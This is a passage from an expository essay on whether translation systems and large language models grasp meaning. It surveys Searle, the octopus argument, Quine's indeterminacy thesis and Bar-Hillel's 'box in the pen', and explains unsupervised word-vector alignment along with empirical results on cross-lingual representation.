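Another difference is that the person in the room may understand the output. The officials in Washington could read the English they had produced, so they learned what each Russian sentence meant. To keep Searle ignorant, the room must translate between two languages he doesn't know, such as Chinese and Korean. But a rule book for Chinese and Korean need not be any better or worse than one for Chinese and English. Whether the operator understands the message depends on which languages he already knew, which suggests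 that we shouldn't use his understanding to judge whether the system represents meaning.

If Searle is right, neither a dedicated translation model nor a large language model understands anything just by running its program, whether people wrote the rules or training produced them. Most of the claims on the ladder could still be true. Suppose the rules have Searle add a mark to a sheet of paper whenever a certain symbol appears, and the marks count the guests in the restaurant. The marks carry information about the story, the procedure uses them to answer questions, and they can be wrong. Searle, who denies that thermostats have beliefs, would say that the marks stand for guests only in the minds of the programmers.

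That objection also assumes that handling symbols by their shape (syntax) is not sufficient for meaning (semantics), a premise Searle made explicit in 1984. Searle offers the room as evidence, but it shows only that handling symbols doesn't reveal their meaning to the person handling them. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the inference from programs to running machines with the argument that recipes are syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and so nobody could make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

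### The feeling of understanding

Searle's evidence for the second premise is that it seems obvious to him, in the room, that he doesn't understand. This is evidence about what he notices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article cites a critic who objected that a person might understand something without being aware of it. In 2010, Searle restated the conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something). According to the article, the original argument doesn't directly support this version.

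Representing what a sentence means and feeling that one understands it can occur separately. In the article's example, someone hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?", has the experience of understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?", and answers "12". The person's feeling of understanding was wrong, but whatever produced the answer processed the right question. English speakers can also feel that they understand a sentence when they don't, as when they read the Spanish "Estoy embarazada" and feel sure that the writer is embarrassed, though it means "I am pregnant".

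Some arguments in this debate concern only conscious experience, such as the feeling of understanding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were properly connected to the world would lack that feeling. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in the same pattern as a brain's nerve signals, mainly to ask whether such a system could have experiences such as pain. Neither argument counts against the claim that a translation system's internal states represent what a sentence says, unless, as Terry Horgan holds, nothing can be about anything without conscious experience. The octopus argument and the intention argument don't appeal to experience, so they challenge that claim more directly.

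### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation M between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to get across. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where the expression e can evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i.

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
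3. Form alone doesn't contain enough evidence for anyone to learn that relation.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It can keep up small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. But when A is fleeing from a bear with only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

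In 2019, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. They were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting, so its failure may reflect its limited exposure to language more than a limit of form in general. Limited exposure doesn't as easily explain why the octopus, when shown a coconut and a mango, couldn't tell which one A's word refers to.

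Now suppose that B speaks only Portuguese and the octopus translates between A and B, having learned from many English messages paired with Portuguese ones. When A calls for help, the octopus translates the message into Portuguese. B, who knows about bears, thinks of a weapon, and the octopus translates B's instructions into English. A may well survive, because the octopus no longer has to come up with the answer.

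The paired messages also weaken the second premise. Both messages in a pair are form, but someone who understood both languages paired them because of what they mean. A pair (e, e′) is evidence that e and e′ share some intent i, although it doesn't reveal i. Bender and Koller give a related example of a model trained on Java programs but never on what the programs do when run. Pairing each program with an equivalent one in Python would still leave out what the programs do, but a model could learn from the pairs which programs are equivalent.

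Under the octopus argument, a dedicated translation model could know which expressions mean the same without knowing what any of them means. This is often enough for translation, but it may not be when the right word depends on facts the text leaves out, such as whether a glass is standing or lying on the table. The argument's prediction is stronger for large language models, since people also ask them for plans and advice. Bender and Koller expect a sufficiently sensitive test of these models to expose the missing connection to the world.

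### The intention argument

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a more radical conclusion from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right kind of intentions.
2. Large language models can't have intentions of that kind.
3. So the outputs of large language models have no literal meaning.

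The first premise draws on ambiguity. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. They conclude that her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could mean anything under some convention, and a speaker has to adopt one convention rather than another. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of them explains why she spoke.

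To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model gives "bat" the same vector whichever sense is meant. This is true of the initial vector, but attention then adjusts it to the surrounding words. They also argue that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about tokens. They say that a model answering a question about the subway from Jackson Heights has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. But this is a claim about what is inside the network, and they infer it from how engineers train networks rather than by examining one.

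Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare chatbot output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. They argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the words, and so give the words an "ersatz meaning".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own view of photocopies seems to exempt translation from their argument. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, even though photocopiers have no intentions, because copying preserves the meaning of Carson's text. They deny that this reasoning extends to text a language model writes itself. But a translation, like a photocopy, starts from an author's text, and it preserves truth conditions if the system has paired words and rules correctly. This holds for both dedicated translation models and language models asked to translate. On their view, anything the language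 model adds unprompted, such as a note on a pun, would still be meaningless.

Those who doubt that text alone can supply meaning can reply with a thought experiment about a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar and text statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to something that accompanies meaning, not to meaning itself. This argument is weaker for models trained on parallel text. If "dog" meant "horse" in English\* and Irish stayed the same, translators would pair "dog" with "capall", the Irish word for "horse", and a dedicated translation model would learn something different. If the words of both languages changed meaning together, the model would learn the same thing as before. It is therefore sensitive to whether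 two words share a meaning, but not to what that meaning is.

None of this establishes that the system represents anything. *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, and nothing in a photocopier is.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's first premise, that meaning must reach outside language. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists, and people can work out that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or, among intelligent ants, be a scent. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, yet people recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and they get a letter delivered. From examples like these, Piantadosi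 and Hill argue roughly as follows:

1. Much of what an expression means lies in its relations to other concepts, as "stamp" is related to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".
2. Text contains evidence of these relations, because people with those concepts wrote it.
3. Language models have learned many of the relations.
4. So language models have some of what meaning consists of.

To support the second premise, they compare text to measurements of the moon's movement, which can be used to work out a theory of gravity because gravity caused the movement. To support the third, they point to models that answer factual questions and extend stories, and to research in which a model trained only on text recovered the main layout of colour space. They accept that the octopus lacks reference, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not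 for others.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations doesn't determine what things are related. Someone who means "and" by a word will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, and it may have nothing to do with sentences. The pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already have meanings. The objection is strong for a single word with two rules, but less clearly so for a whole vocabulary, where each word constrains the others, though W. V. O. Quine doubted that even all the facts about how words are used would leave only one correct translation.

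A dedicated translation model needs some conceptual roles. French uses "timbre" for a postage stamp and "tampon" for a rubber stamp, so training would reward connecting "stamp" with a nearby "letter". But it wouldn't reward inferring that somebody paid for the stamp, because the translation doesn't state that. A language model has to predict text in which people do draw such conclusions. If meaning is conceptual role, the language model has more of it, even where its translations are no better. The training method doesn't show how much meaning either model has. Piantadosi and Hill argue that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other.

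### Reference through a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended language models on the subject of reference itself in 2024. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss their example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, and the one thing she now believes about him is false, since Gödel did it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. Her word refers to him because she got it from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen's case for language models has two premises:

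1. A word refers to what a community uses it for when the user has acquired it by interacting with that community.
2. Language models acquire their words from text that such communities wrote.
3. So their words can refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen challenge both sceptical arguments. Against the octopus argument, they say that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Against the intention argument, they say that if reference requires any intention, a very slight one is enough, such as a general intention to belong to the speech community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they also see none that models can't.

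Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the word from a community but no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that borrowing a reference requires intending to use the word as others do. The case shows that a new intention can cancel a borrowed reference, but it is less obvious whether an intention is also necessary when nobody is renaming anything.

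If a community's use of a word is enough to make it refer, then the "coal" printed by the IBM 701 presumably referred to coal, because the machine got the word from linguists who used it that way. The same would hold for a dedicated translation model as much as for a large language model, with its source words referring through one community and its target words through another. But this argument applies only to words, not to a network's internal states. A network may pass through the same state for "coal" and "ugol'", but no community has ever used that state to talk about anything, so it can't inherit a reference as Lucy's "Peano" does.

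### How an internal state might be grounded

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière deal with internal states directly. In 2023, they gave the name "vector grounding problem" to the question of how a network's vectors could be about anything in the world. Their answer uses a theory of representation from the philosophy of biology and mind:

1. A state is about something if it carries information about it and the system acquired or kept the state because carrying that information was useful.
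2. Predicting text mostly rewards fit with other text, but later training on human judgements can reward getting the world right.
3. So some language models, especially after such training, can have states that are about the world.

On this account, whether a state has meaning depends on its history and the standard that shaped it. Cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. The same two factors, history and standard, also offer an answer to the question of where error comes from.

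Schüle doubts the second premise. He holds that later training mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representation of language largely unchanged, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without that training. The first premise is also difficult to test. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it for that reason. Switching a mechanism off in an experiment tests only its present contribution. They applied the distinction to a simulated agent that follows commands on a grid and, in a pilot, to word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributed to present success, but they could not establish why it had survived training.

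The account is much less favourable to dedicated translation models. Their training rewards agreement with a human translator rather than truth, since a good translation of "The moon is made of cheese" is as false as the original. Training would preserve a state that tracked coal only if it helped the model choose the words a translator would, so the state's function would arguably be to track that choice rather than coal. The case is stronger that a language model trained by people to answer questions truthfully has a state about coal. Whether it also uses that state when it translates is an empirical question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, for the view that the whole dispute over grounding is ultimately empirical too.

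### Understanding as translation

*Understanding is translation*, a short online essay, proposes replacing the question of whether someone understands X with the question of whether they can translate between X and some Y. For example, a self-taught singer can translate heard notes into sung ones but not into notes on a staff. A bilingual person can translate a Japanese sentence containing the word "integral" into English without knowing what an integral is. On this view, once we know which translations a person can make, there is no further question of whether they "really" understand.

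The argument would be very short:

1. To understand X, relative to Y, is to be able to translate between X and Y.
2. Translation systems translate between Russian and English.
3. So they understand Russian relative to English.

The first premise is the one to test. During the Second World War, Alan Turing wrote step-by-step instructions for human clerks working on German ciphers, and the clerks didn't need to know what the instructions were for. A clerk who can't read German could still use a codebook to turn cipher into German and back without a mistake. By the essay's standard, this clerk understands the cipher relative to German, but in the ordinary sense the clerk understands nothing in the message and couldn't tell from it which ship is about to sail.

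A defender can accept both statements. People who ask whether the clerk understands the message usually have other targets in mind, such as ships on a map or orders to a crew, and the clerk can't translate into those. This is consistent, but whether the clerk understands now depends entirely on the choice of target. If any target will do, understanding is trivial, and if the target has to be something like a conclusion, an action or an object, the old disagreements about conceptual role and reference return. Searle had already agreed that understanding comes in many kinds and degrees, but said that his argument needed only clear cases of no understanding, and the clerk looks like one.

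The proposal does help to compare systems. A dedicated Russian-to-English translation model can only turn a Russian sentence into English. A language model can turn the same sentence into French, a summary, an answer to a question or a program that draws the scene. By this measure, the language model understands Russian in more ways, though it isn't necessarily the better translator.

### Meaning in the practice of users

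Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein look for meaning in what people do with words, not in a state of the speaker. This counts against Searle, since parents and teachers correct a child's words by what the child says and does, with no access to what the child feels. Some of them think that it also counts against language models. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, combines Wittgenstein with Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of what each of them is committed to. In outline:

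1. Words have meaning within practices where people hold one another to correct use.
2. To take part, one must make commitments that others can challenge, and bear the consequences if they fail.
3. A language model does neither.
4. So its outputs have meaning only through the people who interpret and use them.

The second premise seems too demanding, because people credit toddlers with understanding some words long before they hold them to commitments. Making models more capable can't test the third premise, because Fenoglio takes it to concern a position in a practice rather than an ability, and says no behaviour could establish it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

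This view applies equally to dedicated translation models and large language models. If either mistranslates a clause in a contract, the readers decide that it is an error, and the people who relied on the translation are held responsible for the error. A correct translation is fully meaningful to its readers. Fenoglio therefore treats whether the system itself understands as a secondary question. But readers' standards only determine which translations count as correct. The system's internal states still matter for explaining how it produces so many correct translations.

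## Translating without parallel text

When a system translates correctly, the simplest explanation is that people who understood both languages had already worked out how expressions in one correspond to expressions in the other. Linguists did this in 1954, and human translators do it for any system trained on parallel text. A system that has only a collection of English texts and a separate collection of Irish ones lacks this help. Like Weaver's colleague with the Turkish message, it can rely only on regularities in the texts, so a correct translation has to come from structure that the two languages share.

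### Matching two sets of word vectors

The method starts with single words. A program reads a large amount of text in one language and adjusts a vector for each word until the vectors predict well which words occur near each other. "Coffee" and "tea" occur near many of the same words, so their vectors end up close together. The program then does the same for the other language. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, even for English and Vietnamese. A word's position depends only on its relations to other words, so the position is a crude version of what conceptual-role theorists call meaning.

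Suppose first that some word pairs are known. Put the vectors of the English words into the columns of a matrix X, and those of their Irish partners into Y in the same order. The task is to find the matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between each mapped English word and its partner. Researchers usually restrict W to rotations and reflections, because these leave the distances among the English words unchanged. In that case

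‖WX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WXYᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the best W makes that trace as large as possible. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With Z = UᵀWV, the trace becomes σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … No entry of Z can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

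W = UVᵀ.

To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by W and looks for the nearest Irish word.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, showed how to find W when no pairs are known. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, and at the same time adjusted W to make the discriminator fail. When it can no longer tell the two sets apart, they roughly coincide. The program then takes frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as known pairs, and computes W again with the formula above. One further correction deals with words that lie close to very many others and would otherwise turn up as translations far too often. The program scores a candidate y for the source word x as

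2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y),

where cos measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

### When several mappings fit equally well

An invented example shows what this method can and can't determine. Each word's vector has only two numbers, and the Irish words are arranged like the English ones, but rotated.

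| English word | Position | Irish word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | rí | (−1, 1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | banríon | (1, 1) |
| man | (−1, 1) | fear | (−1, −1) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | bean | (1, −1) |
| crown | (2, 1) | coróin | (−1, 2) |

Without "crown" and "coróin", each language has four words at the corners of a square. There are 24 ways to pair them, and eight of these preserve every distance: four rotations (by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections (in the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the two diagonals). The correct one is the anticlockwise quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). But the reflection that sends (x, y) to (y, x) fits the distances just as well. It translates "king" as "banríon" and "queen" as "rí", and it also swaps men and women. A system with this mapping would get everyone's sex wrong, and no one could detect the error from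 the distances alone.

The fifth word, "crown", determines which of the eight mappings is correct. It lies off all four axes of symmetry, so each mapping sends it to a different place: (2, 1), (−1, 2), (−2, −1), (1, −2), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Only the quarter turn puts it on "coróin". If "crown" had been on an axis, at (2, 0), two mappings would have remained possible, and if it had been at the centre, all eight would have. Knowing that "king" means "rí" would also rule out six of the eight mappings, even without "crown".

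Exact symmetries are unlikely in real word vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions and represent many thousands of words, but a crude enough method still encounters them. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the averages and the spread of the two sets of vectors. Spread along an axis is the same in both directions, so matching it doesn't determine the sign of each axis. The method failed even with a step to resolve the signs, and they attributed the failure to using only overall statistics.

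Even a unique match between two languages is reliable only if their speakers write similar things about subjects such as kings and crowns. English\* is the imaginary language with the same text statistics as English but different meanings. A system without parallel text would map English\* the same way it maps English, and the mapping would be wrong wherever the meanings differ.

### Early results and their limits

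The results were surprising in 2017. Choosing from 200,000 candidate translations, Conneau and colleagues' method found a correct Spanish translation for 81.7 per cent of 1,500 English test words, slightly more than a mapping learned from 5,000 known pairs (81.4). It did worse than such a mapping for Russian (44.0 against 51.7) and Chinese (32.5 against 42.7). They also translated Esperanto sentences into English one word at a time. This scored only 14.3 on BLEU, and "mi" ("I") came out as "sorry", but a reader could mostly tell what the sentences were about. Other researchers soon built on this work to translate whole sentences, training a network to repair corrupted sentences and to recover a sentence from the network's own translation of it.

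The languages in these tests were favourable. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) ran the same program on other languages and compared it with a version that starts from words spelled identically in both languages, such as many names.

| From English into | Correct with no pairs (%) | Correct with identical spellings (%) |
|---|---|---|
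| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

More text did not help, since the program still failed with a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words. The program could match Finnish and Estonian with each other (29.6 per cent), so neither language is impossible to match. About one run in ten succeeded moderately for Finnish, Greek and Estonian, which suggests that some shared structure was there but the search usually missed it.

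Søgaard and colleagues also tested the assumption that the two sets of vectors have the same shape. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks. The networks were identical in only one of ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations. Networks can be more or less similar, though, and their similarity predicted translation accuracy well across the language pairs (a correlation of about 0.89).

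English and Spanish matched well when both collections of text came from Wikipedia, or both from parliamentary debates, or both from medical documents. When the subject matter differed, accuracy fell almost to zero. The shared structure therefore depends on people having written about the same things, and Wikipedia in two languages is already close to a parallel text. Accuracy also fell to zero when the English and Spanish vectors came from two different algorithms.

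Zero scores persisted for distant pairs such as English and Japanese. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) traced these scores to a first rough match too poor for the later steps to improve, and proposed a way to start from a better one. In *SimAlign*, Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used vectors learned without parallel text to find which words correspond within English–German sentence pairs. Their method beat a good statistical program that had learned from 100,000 such pairs.

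### Translating between models

More recent work removes the need for both sets of vectors to come from the same algorithm. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates between the vectors that different neural networks assign to whole passages. Its program, vec2vec, receives a million passages as vectors from one network and a million different passages as vectors from another, and learns to map both kinds into a common space and back out. It is trained to produce vectors that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, to return a vector nearly unchanged after a round trip through the other network's space, and to keep the distances between passages roughly the same.

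In the test, the program had to pick out a passage's vector from 8,192 candidates produced by the other network. It was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the networks. On medical records, which are unlike the training text, it was right 1 to 60 per cent of the time when the two networks were of different basic types. Accuracy was also lower with CLIP, a network trained partly on images, ranging from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task. These are a simpler kind of mapping, like W.

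Jha and colleagues take their results to support a strong form of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that networks trained on the same kind of data for the same purpose converge on one underlying structure. The results are good evidence that the structure doesn't belong to one particular network. They are weaker evidence that it is independent of a particular language, since both networks had processed English passages from the same source, and weaker still that it reflects the world. Two networks could converge because both represent what English texts are about, or because both capture the same patterns in English.

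### Artificial languages

With natural languages, it is hard to know how much shared names, numbers and borrowed words help a system. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) controlled for this in *mOthello* by using the board game Othello. They invented languages that describe the same games with different tokens, so a move on a given square might be "a" in one language and "q" in another. They trained small language models to predict legal next moves, with each game appearing in only one language, chosen at random.

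To test whether a model used the same internal states for both languages, Hua and colleagues trained a probe to read the board position from the model's states during games in one language, then applied it to games in the other. When the languages had no tokens in common, the probe got 53 per cent of the squares right. One shared token, which they call an anchor, raised this to 82 per cent, and two raised it to 97 per cent, about as high as for a single language. More complicated languages, which used several tokens for a move, needed four anchors. Two languages with no tokens in common also came to share states if each had anchors in common with a third.

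The models used these shared states to predict moves. Hua and colleagues edited the board position inside a model using a probe trained on the other language. The predicted moves changed to suit the new position almost as reliably as with a probe trained on the same language. This supports the second claim on the ladder for Othello, though the task was to continue a game rather than translate one.

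The low score without anchors is harder to interpret because Othello has symmetries. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal. So if two languages each have one token per move and share no tokens, four ways of matching them fit the rules equally well. A model might use the same states for both languages but with the board turned round in one, and the probe would then get most squares wrong. Hua and colleagues found a related case, in which the probe recovered the board almost perfectly but with black and white swapped. They counted this as a shared representation because a board with its colours reversed carries the same information.

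Shared states do not guarantee that what a model later learns in one language will carry over to another. When Hua and colleagues trained a model further on games in one language, its play in the other did not improve, even with anchors. It improved only when they had trained the model from the start to answer in the same set of tokens for both languages.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models of about two million parameters on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were in two artificial languages that shared only names, cities and years. Every model could recall more than 99 per cent of the facts in the language it had learned them in. When the models were tested in the other language, recall ranged from 40 to 100 per cent across models. Those that did well had developed the same internal states for a fact in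 both languages early in training, while those that did badly had stored it separately for each language.

Models were more likely to keep the two languages separate when the language of a text was easy to recognise and when knowing it helped to predict the answer, for instance because Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. When Blum and colleagues added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages, recall across languages improved, even if no fact appeared in both.

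The two studies seem to conflict on whether shared states are enough for transfer, probably because Blum and colleagues' languages used the same words for the answers, much like the shared tokens that made transfer possible in Othello. Both studies show that a model can perform well in two languages without connecting them, so we can't infer a shared representation of natural languages from good performance in each.

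### Translations hidden in training text

Large language models may see parallel text in training even though nobody gives them sentence pairs on purpose, so they are not a clean test of translation without it. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) looked in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. Only 0.34 per cent of the training passages contained a translated sentence pair, but this came to more than 30 million pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. Some came with labels such as "French:" or "Traduction:". Putting each language's own name for itself in the prompt ("Français:") improved translations out of English by about 14 points on chrF, which measures overlap in characters.

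Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the pairs they had found. When translating into English from widely used languages, a model with one billion parameters scored 7.4 BLEU points lower without the pairs, while a model with eight billion scored only about two or three points lower. The larger model had evidently learned to translate from other data too. Those data might still have been translations, because the search could not detect single words and phrases that appeared next to their translations.

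That fits Balashov's hypothesis. He calls learning from nearby translations local and learning from separate texts on the same subject global. Global learning could draw on an English article about climate change and a German one about "Klimawandel". Once a model has learned how "Klimawandel" relates to other German words, it can reduce its prediction errors by reusing what it has learned about climate change in English. Balashov thinks each kind of learning helps the other throughout training, as occasional translated sentences link the two languages and make more of the separate texts useful. The translated sentences would then work like the anchors in Othello.

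Local learning could produce a surface mapping copied from human translators, whereas global learning needs structure that the languages share. Balashov predicts that larger models will depend less on sentence pairs. The experiment on PaLM's training text fits this prediction, but it compared only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards. He also suggests testing models on familiar idioms and new metaphors. If he is right, a model should translate the idioms with short, standard equivalents and the metaphors with longer explanations.

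### Quine's radical translator

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine considered translation without parallel text in his 1960 book *Word and Object*, long before these systems existed. He imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker agrees. But "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" passes every such test too, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one.

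Asking further questions doesn't settle which translation is correct. The linguist could point to an ear and a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but a rival linguist could translate the words for "the same" as "belongs together with", and both translations would again fit the answer. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet conflict with each other. According to Quine, behaviour contains all the facts there are about meaning, so if it fits both manuals, nothing makes one correct and the other wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this is not a claim about how little the linguist can find out.

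Quine offered a proof that the truth values of sentences don't determine what their words refer to. We can reinterpret every name to refer to a stand-in for its usual object, so that a rabbit's name refers to the whole universe except that rabbit. We can then count "runs" as true of the stand-in whenever the rabbit runs, and adjust all other words in the same way. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although every name now refers to something else. Quine had only what he called a plausible conjecture about whole sentences.

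Matching vector spaces can't answer the argument about words, because changing what all the words refer to in this way leaves every text unchanged, and so also the vectors and the mapping W. The method pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", so any doubt about what "rabbit" refers to applies equally to "gavagai". The method can still be used to translate, since translation only requires that the two words match.

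It is more relevant to rival manuals for sentences. Quine's linguist collects reactions to rabbits, whereas W has to fit the relations among many thousands of words at once. In English texts, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" occur near very different words. A manual that used the second phrase, and therefore also needed "belongs together with" in place of "the same", would match the two languages less closely. Just as "crown" eliminated seven of the eight mappings, a large vocabulary may leave one mapping that fits clearly better than any other.

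Quine could accept all this and still deny that the best fit is the correct translation. The method's designers chose to measure fit by distances between vectors, and a different measure might favour a different manual. Quine allowed that practical translators prefer manuals that are simple and make the speakers' beliefs reasonable, but he denied that translators who follow these preferences discover a meaning that was already there. So the method picks one manual, but whether that manual is correct depends on whether patterns of use determine which translation is correct. Someone who thinks they do has a reply to Quine, at least where the best mapping is unique.

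Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high. In the square, for example, adding a fifth word reduces the number of equally good mappings from eight to two or one, depending on where the word lies. The failures with Finnish and Estonian don't support Quine, because a program's failure to find a translation doesn't show that there are several equally good ones.

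### Claimed cases from ethnography

Quine never found a real example of two rival manuals, and wrote of the thesis about sentences, "this I despair of documenting". One example he discussed came from the philosopher Gerald Massey, whose manual translates every general term as its opposite and adjusts words like "and" and "all" to compensate. It resembles the Othello board with its colours swapped. Quine thought the manual depended on perversely taking speakers to deny whatever they seem to assert.

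Severo and da Silva claim to have found real cases of indeterminacy of translation in studies of Amazonian peoples (*Indícios empíricos de indeterminação da tradução em estudos etnográficos brasileiros*, 2025). The anthropologist Aparecida Vilaça translates the Wari' expression "om ka nok wa" as "not dislike", while Wari' who speak Portuguese and missionaries in the region translate it as "love". One Wari' man used it to write "I love you" to his wife on a wooden heart. Severo and da Silva argue that both translations allow roughly equally fluent conversation, but that nobody could switch between them from sentence to sentence, because "Jesus does not dislike you" would sound strange to a Christian.

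However, as Bostrom pointed out about Quine's own formulations, ordinary translations must also preserve things like emotional connotation, so two of them can clash without differing in truth conditions. "Love" and "not dislike" could be an example. Portuguese may have no phrase with both the warmth of the Wari' expression and its suggestion that affection has to overcome an original hostility. Vilaça can explain what each translation leaves out, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no fact about what the expression means.

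In the second case, the Juruna often add a particle to their descriptions. Those who speak Portuguese translate one such sentence as "It's raining for me", while the anthropologist Tânia Lima took it to mean something like "It's raining where I am". These translations may well have different truth conditions, because many Amazonian peoples hold that what a thing is depends on who perceives it, so that what is blood to us is beer to a jaguar. But the Juruna also say "It's a jaguar for me", and "It's a jaguar where I am" is a poor translation of that. The wider pattern of use therefore seems to favour the Juruna speakers' own translation, whereas Quine's thesis requires a case in which all the evidence fits both manuals equally well.

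## Ambiguous sentences and mistranslations as tests of understanding

Quine imagined sentences with two translations that would fit equally well whatever the speakers said. Translators more often meet sentences whose words allow two translations, although every reader knows which is right. If readers can tell because of what they know about the world, such sentences seem a good test of whether a translation system has anything like that knowledge.

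### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, tells a very short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. Its key sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have no single word for both. Bar-Hillel, a logician, argued roughly as follows:

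1. In this story, "pen" means a playpen, and a translator has to use the word for one.
2. Readers can tell because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens.
3. To have knowledge like this in general, a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" and the ability to draw conclusions from it.
4. Nobody can give a machine these things in the foreseeable future.
5. So until then, no machine will translate as reliably as a qualified human.

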